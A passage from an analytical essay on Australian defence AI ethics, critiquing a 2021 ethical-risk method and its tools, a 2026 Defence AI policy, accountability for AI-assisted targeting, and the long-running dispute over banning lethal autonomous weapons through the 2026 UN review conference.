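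The bigger problem is the rating, because teams are instructed to rate the risk "to the project objectives" if they do not address the issue. In the example, danger to the project and danger to patients roughly coincide, because a warning system that misses hospitals has failed. The two differ when the people at risk have no influence over the project. If the software overlooks unmarked village clinics, patients could die without the customer ever hearing of the fault, and the project could still meet its objectives. The report's completed row on unjust bias gives "increase stakeholder buy-in" as an example of a good outcome. A separate column for harm to people would fix this with fairly little work.

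The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) is for larger programmes, and in it a contractor explains how it will meet Defence's legal and ethical requirements for AI software. The draft instructions repeat most of the checklist and add design milestones for legal and ethical tests, supervision of subcontractors, training requirements and the contractor's methods for answering the five facet questions. Defence could use the plan to track progress and prepare for an Article 36 review, though even a good plan describes only the tests a contractor intends to run, not their results.

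A contractor has to write a LEAPP if an ethical risk assessment comes out "above a certain threshold". Devitt and colleagues never define the threshold, and none of the tools produces a score that could be compared with it. The matrix rates issues one at a time, with no rule for combining the ratings, so it is unclear whether one "high" rating is enough to require a LEAPP. It is also unclear who makes the assessment, and a contractor that rated its own project would have a reason to keep the result below the threshold. Restricting the plan to larger programmes could also leave out risky projects, because a cheap armed drone could be riskier than an expensive logistics system.

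The draft also refers contractors to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" whose document number is left as "XXXX". Devitt and colleagues describe the draft as an example without official approval, and they planned to ask Defence and industry for comments before anyone considered it for contracts. That excuses the missing document number, but the threshold is harder to excuse because it determines who has to do the work.

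### Two trials of the method

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article with the same main title as the report, describes how the developers of Athena AI used the matrix. Scholz was again a co-author. Athena AI looks for protected symbols, non-combatants and signs of surrender or injury, then alerts an operator that a person or object is off limits. Its developers used MinAI as an ethical foundation, but an operator can ignore Athena AI's alert, whereas MinAI would override the order.

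Development began with scenarios written by a former military legal officer. Lawyers, philosophers and human factors experts then discussed how software might help people apply the law. Their discussions led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of prompts from the Open Data Institute, to ask questions such as what happens if the system mislabels something. It used the answers in the risk matrix, which it reviewed at every project milestone. One result is that the developers can trace each neural network to its training data and its performance on footage that was new to it.

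This shows that a small company can use the matrix throughout a real project, but it is much weaker evidence that the matrix makes a system safer. Roberson and colleagues give no miss rate or false alarm rate for Athena AI, and they describe independent testing as still under way. Four of the six authors worked for TAS, which had supported the project, and another worked for Athena AI. The project started in 2018, and some of its methods became tools in the 2021 report, so the case study partly tests the method on a project that helped produce it.

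In the Defence Connect profile, TAS credits Athena AI with several million dollars in further investment and military orders in Australia and allied countries, which is evidence of demand. But Roberson and colleagues think industry will take up this kind of work only if it is mandated, for example in the rules for buying and testing equipment.

The other trial came from DSTG. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to an imagined system that would let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. They based the system on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, the US, the UK and Canada built together. One full-time researcher had about three months for the work. She and her colleagues adapted parts of the checklist, went through all 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios about what might go wrong. They did not use the matrix or the LEAPP.

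The topics raised some hard questions about accountability. For instance, a future system might track an operator's eyes and voice for signs of stress, and show less information when the operator is overloaded. This could prevent mistakes, but it might also hide information the operator needed. Gaetjens and colleagues ask what it would then mean to hold the operator accountable. They raise a similar question about an operator who sees a better course of action that the software doesn't offer.

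They called the method comprehensive and effective, but Devitt was an author of both reports, so their requests for improvement are more informative. They wanted a guidebook with worked examples, a glossary that defined even basic terms such as "ethical risk", clearer links between the facets and the tools, and a rating from 1 to 3 for each topic so that teams could focus on the most serious risks. They also urged Defence to develop an accountability framework for decisions made by or with AI.

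### Its place in Defence policy

When Defence released the method in 2021, an air force commander hoped that projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, would apply the tools. Neither of the 2022 case studies involved that aircraft. TAS later produced a Responsible AI for Defence toolkit, which Defence Connect describes as a way to identify and manage the legal, regulatory and ethical issues of autonomous systems. It is unclear from that description how far the toolkit builds on the checklist, matrix and LEAPP.

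The federal government's 2024 policy on its own use of AI exempted the defence portfolio, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Department of Defence did not publish its own rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, until March 2026. They require lawful use, controls in proportion to risk, and adherence to five principles: AI must be accountable, explainable, human-centric, and reliable and secure, and its design must allow people to detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

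The policy does not mention the 2021 report or any of its tools, even in the list of related documents. Some of the ideas are similar, such as managing risk from research to retirement and seeking early legal advice on Article 36. But the Department of Defence names other sources for its principles, mainly civilian ones, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence. Defence could still ask for a LEAPP in a particular contract, but the policy does not require contractors to write one.

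The policy improves on the method in two ways. It ties controls to the "likely and potential consequences" of a technology, including unintended ones, which would cover the patients in the village clinic. It also partly meets the request by Gaetjens and colleagues for an accountability framework. Each AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who documents and accepts its risks and limitations. An officer who hands over the role must explain those risks to the successor and record the transfer. But like the method, the policy sets no numerical threshold for deciding when a risk needs more work.

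### Who decides, and who answers for it

The most direct criticism comes from Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*. The Australian method was one of only three they knew of that defence organisations had published for putting AI ethics principles into practice. They object that it doesn't explain how to get from a facet to a requirement. An engineer given the question "How can AI be trusted?" still needs to know whether missing 5% of hospitals is acceptable. They add that the method specifies no wider process to ensure that two teams with the same system would reach similar answers.

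Blanchard and colleagues treat the facets as Australia's official principles. This is unfair, because the report deliberately does not propose principles and disclaims official status. Their criticism still holds, however, because the method leaves matters such as the threshold and the 5% limit to its users. Gaetjens and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the method, had much the same difficulty.

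Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas call this kind of problem "ethics devolution" in a companion article, *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024). An institution adopts principles and leaves its employees to interpret them, but the employees may lack the expertise or time, or may choose the most convenient interpretation. Taddeo and colleagues would give the job to an independent ethics board that includes military, legal and technical experts, technology companies, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross. The board would divide a system's life into stages, work out what the principles require at each stage and set criteria for cases where principles conflict.

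A board could define the LEAPP threshold and set an acceptable miss rate, which the Australian tools do not do, and it would have less reason than a contractor to choose lenient numbers. Taddeo and colleagues are probably too hopeful about consensus, since a board that included both weapons makers and their opponents might never agree on a miss rate. The board would also need real independence from Defence. The 2026 policy creates no such board and relies on existing bodies, such as parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, for outside scrutiny.

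In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler warns that confidence scores and "procedural validation" can work as a "moral car wash", so that leaders experience violence as technically authorised and stop treating it as their own decision. A complete risk matrix could contribute to this if a commander sees that every row is closed and concludes that the ethical questions are closed too. Filler also distinguishes traceability, a record of how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result.

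Devitt and colleagues say that the method aims to ensure accountability by assigning a person to each risk and making humans accountable for how they deal with it. This is better than leaving ethics to everyone in general, but the person named in the matrix is responsible for an action, such as testing the software on pictures of smoky roofs. The test manager's job is finished once the testing is done, and the row does not include the commander who relies on the software two years later.

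Naming people could even push blame downwards. Devitt and colleagues cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator takes the blame for the failure of a much larger system. A junior test manager named beside "protected symbols" could likewise be blamed for a strike on a hospital, even if a senior officer had cut the testing budget.

The records can also make it harder to evade responsibility, as Filler accepts. If the commander received a file showing that nobody tested the software in smoke, "the system was certified" is a poor excuse for relying on it in those conditions. This depends on the limitations reaching the person who orders the attack. The 2026 policy requires Accountable Officers to pass them on to one another, but its examples of such officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. The commander remains accountable for the decision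 to strike, and needs to know about the lack of testing in smoke at least as much as those officers do.

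## The dispute over banning autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, 122 AI and robotics academics in Australia asked Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull to support an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), organised their open letter, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017). Canadian researchers released a similar letter at the same time. Its signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017).

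The Australian academics warned that autonomous weapons would allow war on a greater scale than ever before and at speeds people cannot comprehend, with machines deciding who lives and dies. They wanted Australia to announce its support for a ban at that month's meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. In The Conversation's *Dear Prime Minister, we'd like you to join the call*, Walsh added that more capable autonomous weapons would destabilise world politics and become another weapon of mass destruction, an objection that applies even if the weapons make no mistakes.

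The government declined. Walsh's web page for the letter, *Open Letter to PM of Australia*, summarises the reply from Julie Bishop, then foreign minister. She considered a ban premature but promised Article 36 reviews and said there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous weapons. The academics had asked for "meaningful human control", which is a much stricter standard, because just switching a weapon on counts as interaction.

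### The argument that a ban would cost lives

Galliott and Scholz answered the letter in their 2018 article. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conventional weapons already kill people by mistake.
2. AI in weapons could prevent some of these deaths.
3. A ban on AI in weapons would block that AI.
4. Therefore, a ban would cost lives.

Conventional weapons kill people by mistake. Human Rights Watch reported, for example, that three drone strikes by Burkina Faso's military killed at least 60 civilians at two crowded markets and a funeral between August and November 2023. The government said it was targeting Islamist fighters.

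AI could plausibly prevent some deaths too, but this depends heavily on the type of AI. In the Burkina Faso strikes, for example, a detector that looks for red crosses would not have recognised a market. Galliott and Scholz suggest, as one example, that AI could stop a stolen police handgun from firing for anyone except its owner. They don't estimate how many deaths such devices would prevent.

A ban on AI in weapons would almost by definition block this AI, so the important question is whether anyone was asking for such a ban. Galliott and Scholz say that the campaigners appear to want "a complete ban on AI in weapons", and they had some grounds for this. The letter's heading refers to the "weaponization" of AI, and the academics urged Australia to take a stand "against weaponizing AI". Galliott and Scholz also point to the campaigners' vision of a world full of miniature "slaughterbots".

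But the letter's next sentence is much narrower. In it, the academics objected to lethal autonomous weapons that leave people without meaningful control over which targets are legitimate and when to use lethal force, and those are the weapons they asked Turnbull to help ban. They even listed the military, along with medicine and education, among the fields AI was already improving.

Galliott and Scholz also wrongly attribute the academics' letter to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012. The campaign's demands were no broader than the academics'. In SafeGround's *Stay In Command Transcripts* (2025), Mary Wareham of the campaign says it has been careful to seek a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which leaves out weapons already in service. SafeGround, an Australian member of the campaign, calls in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate;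 Time for Clearer Policy* for a ban on autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control or that target human beings, and for regulation of the others, so the campaign is not seeking to remove all AI from weapons.

### Whether a ban would cover MinAI

If an air force adds MinAI to a guided bomb, a person still chooses the target, and the software can only stop the strike. The bomb is therefore not an autonomous weapon system, and none of these demands would ban it. Galliott and Scholz make this less clear when they describe such a device as "an autonomous weapon system equipped with AI" that might intervene to save lives.

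If the bomb called off its strike on a hospital and then picked a different target for itself, it would become an autonomous weapon, which is another reason for planners to choose a safe place for it to go in advance. An air force could also put MinAI in a drone that searches for its own targets. A ban would cover that drone because it searches for its own targets, not because it can refuse to attack.

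The premise has another possible defence, which Galliott and Scholz don't raise. A seeker that recognises ambulances could, with different software, recognise tanks and attack them, and an inspector could not tell from looking at the bomb which software it carried. A treaty strict enough to prevent that conversion might also restrict the seekers that MinAI needs. This is a reasonable worry about drafting and verifying a treaty, but careful drafting might resolve it.

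The conclusion also needs more support. A ban that blocked MinAI would keep out other weapons too, and those weapons might kill more people than MinAI would save. Galliott and Scholz do not make this comparison.

A single treaty could ban autonomous weapons and recommend MinAI for other weapons. Galliott and Scholz suggest that the ability to detect protected objects could become a recommended standard for weapons. They cite the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states left room for further agreements as weapons improved.

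A better argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might spare more civilians than soldiers do. The law scholar Rain Liivoja made a cautious version of this claim in the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019), saying that autonomous systems may be more reliable than people in certain high-risk circumstances. Galliott and Scholz cannot easily make this argument, because they regard MaxAI as a distant prospect and prone to fatal errors.

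Galliott and Scholz kept their target broad in 2020. Their handbook chapter has a section called "Why Banning Weaponized AI Is a Bad Idea", and in its abstract they trace public fears to warnings about an approaching "singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence) and another world war. Neither appears in the 2017 letter. They also call AI "less of a weapon than it is a military enabler" in the abstract. If so, a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect most military AI.

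Scholz's views on a ban are hard to establish beyond what he signed with Galliott. He was the named author of a 2020 TAS submission to a government consultation on an AI Action Plan, but it is unclear whether the submission discussed a ban. His 2021 account of people giving goals to machines concerned how to direct the machines, not which weapons the law should forbid.

### Galliott's change of side

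Galliott had once supported the campaign. He signed an open letter calling for a pre-emptive ban, then had what he described as a "radical change in opinion" in 2015, according to Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*. He came to regret contributing to "fearmongering". His earlier support makes it more surprising that he and Scholz misread the campaign's demands in 2018.

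His stated reason for changing sides differed from the article's argument. He thought states would never agree to a ban, so it was better to work with the people developing the weapons. He has been right so far, but that doesn't show that a ban would be wrong. States have also agreed to a similar ban before, using the CCW in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before their use had spread.

In March 2019, Galliott and Liivoja announced a five-year, A$9 million study of how to embed ethics and law in autonomous military systems. TAS funded it, and their two universities contributed A$3.5 million. They planned to survey Defence personnel, pair lawyers and ethicists with engineers, set up an ethics advisory board, and explore AI that alerts soldiers to ambulances and hospitals. Scholz's centre was therefore paying for research by his co-author Galliott, who now, like Scholz, had a professional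 interest in military autonomy. It is unclear whether Scholz helped choose the project.

Wareham called the research "doomed" and said AI experts widely believed that nobody would ever be able to program ethics and the laws of war into machines. This is a poor objection to MinAI, which needs to recognise a painted symbol but doesn't need to understand why hospitals matter, though it is a better one to software that would judge proportionality.

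Walsh's criticism is harder to answer. He told Computerworld that autonomous weapons would carry out any order, "however evil it was", and would turn up on the black market. MinAI would not stop someone planning a massacre, who would buy a weapon without it or remove it.

Galliott dismissed the backlash as coming from a small group of "absolute pacifist peaceniks". But in a December 2018 Ipsos poll, 59% of Australians surveyed opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 15% supported it. The poll did not ask about his project, but concern about these weapons was not confined to pacifists.

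### What human control is for

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch asked Australia to support a treaty and to help write meaningful human control into international law. The group's main objection is that a weapon without such control hands decisions about life and death to a machine. Galliott and Scholz could fairly say that their guided bomb leaves the decision to kill with a human and adds a safeguard, but not that a drone that finds its own targets does so, even one with MinAI.

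Human Rights Watch also worries about security and the spread of autonomous weapons to other countries. Fitting a safeguard to Australia's weapons would not address either problem.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's position is more compatible with MinAI. Owuamanam (2026) summarises its October 2025 position paper in *The machines must not choose who dies*. The Red Cross wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons posing an unacceptable risk of violating international humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones, and strictly regulate the rest. Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker, goes further and would ban any autonomous weapon designed to target people.

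MinAI could be one condition for permitting an autonomous weapon, since it might reduce the risk of hitting marked hospitals. But it would not make an unpredictable weapon predictable. If a drone mistook a school bus for an army truck, MinAI would not stop the attack, because the bus has no emblem for it to detect.

The deepest disagreement is over autonomous weapons that work perfectly. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers do. They still object that such weapons would use force to the full extent the law allows, whereas soldiers can always decide not to fire, because the law of war permits them to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to.

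Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because someone holding up his trousers looked like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist".

One reply is that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, so removing their emotions might save more people than it kills. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this is a problem for arguments based on compassion. Their own argument is based on the soldier's ability to choose, whatever the motive. In their view, when humans make the decisions, someone may still depart from the expected course for a reason nobody foresaw.

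This objection also applies to MinAI. The software can stop a strike only for reasons its designers chose in advance, and those don't include a man holding up his trousers. The person who orders a MinAI strike can decide against it beforehand, which is an advantage over an autonomous weapon. But once the bomb is falling, nobody can spare a soldier out of pity, even though the software can still keep the bomb from hitting a marked hospital.

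The strength of the argument for preserving a soldier's freedom to show mercy depends on the casualty numbers that Shany and Shereshevsky set aside. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, preserving that freedom by using soldiers would double civilian deaths. If both killed about the same number, the argument would be much stronger.

### Australia's system of control

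Australia submitted a paper explaining its approach to human control, "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems", to the UN talks in March 2019 (listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*). The system has nine stages, from a weapon's legal framework and design, through testing, training and orders for its use, to evaluation afterwards.

The idea is that many people control a weapon at different times, so control does not depend on one operator at the moment of attack. For a drone that hunts enemy radars, lawyers might review the design, engineers might test how well it recognises radars, and a commander might restrict it to one valley for two hours. Staff would check afterwards what it hit, but no one would necessarily approve each attack beforehand.

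This is a sensible description of how armed forces manage weapons, and operators who supervise a drone from a distance may add little if they accept whatever it suggests. But the dispute is partly about what "control" means. Shany and Shereshevsky note that meaningful human control, read broadly, could include design and deployment, but they require an operator who can intervene in the targeting decision. Australia's system could satisfy the broad reading without meeting their requirement. Galliott conceded something similar in 2019, when he said the human involved with a robot in autonomous mode would be "very distant from any effect".

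The stages also need standards. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) presents the system as Australia's way to connect broad principles with practice, and asks what legal standard applies to such a structure so that performance metrics can measure it. For the radar-hunting drone, someone has to decide how many civilian radio masts it may mistake for radars before it fails testing.

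Australia has used this approach as an alternative to a ban. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a November 2018 statement by its Permanent Mission in Geneva, Australia called a ban "premature at this stage". It argued that states had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons and no broad understanding of the technology, and that some doubted such weapons existed or were viable.

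The same statement describes uncontrolled or unpredictable systems as having "no military utility". If Australia believes this, it should lose very little by accepting the ban the Red Cross wants on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Australia might still object that other states would stretch the definition or ignore the treaty, but those objections are about how to write and enforce a ban.

In *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), Australia's mission in Geneva also warned that cheap autonomous weapons could reach armed groups and irresponsible states, partly because the technology has no traceable precursor materials. Australia's system of control cannot address this danger, because careful testing in Australia would not stop an armed group from buying drones elsewhere.

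Australia's official position has changed little since then. In 2023, it told the UN General Assembly that the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding treaty. That November it joined a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023) describes the declaration as setting out practical measures such as adequate training and safeguards. The declaration is voluntary, and Human Rights Watch considers such measures no substitute for new law.

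### Spending and the UN talks to December 2026

Meanwhile, Australia has spent heavily on military autonomy. In 2023 it launched an accelerator for new defence technology, with A$3.4 billion over ten years, according to Stanley (2025), in *Degrees of Defence*. That money is not only for autonomous systems. Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban*, reports that Australia has also committed A$1.7 billion to the Ghost Shark, an underwater drone, and more than A$2 billion to the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft. In a trial in late 2025, a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile. Both systems can carry out strikes, but this alone does not make either of them an autonomous weapon system.

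Powell also describes TAS as disbanded. Its former chief executive, Glen Schafer, told her that autonomous weapons should record every data point and decision so that investigators can check compliance with the law. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker questioned the usual demand for a "human in the loop". He said this requires a reliable communications link, and a force with one might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. This point favours MinAI, which would work without a link. But Baker also thinks it is misguided to call a weapon ethical, since the commander or operator decides what is ethically appropriate.

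Australia still opposed a new binding treaty in 2026, as did Russia and the United States, on the grounds that existing law is sufficient. Owuamanam counts more than 120 states in favour of a treaty, and in December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6.

But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to agree on binding rules by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations at that year's review conference. When the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to making it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for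 blocking stronger language. Australia's position at the conference is unclear.

The outcome leaves Australia free to continue with its system of control and its drones. No treaty has blocked MinAI in the eight years since Galliott and Scholz proposed it, so a ban is not the reason if weapons still lack a device that recognises a red cross and aborts the attack.
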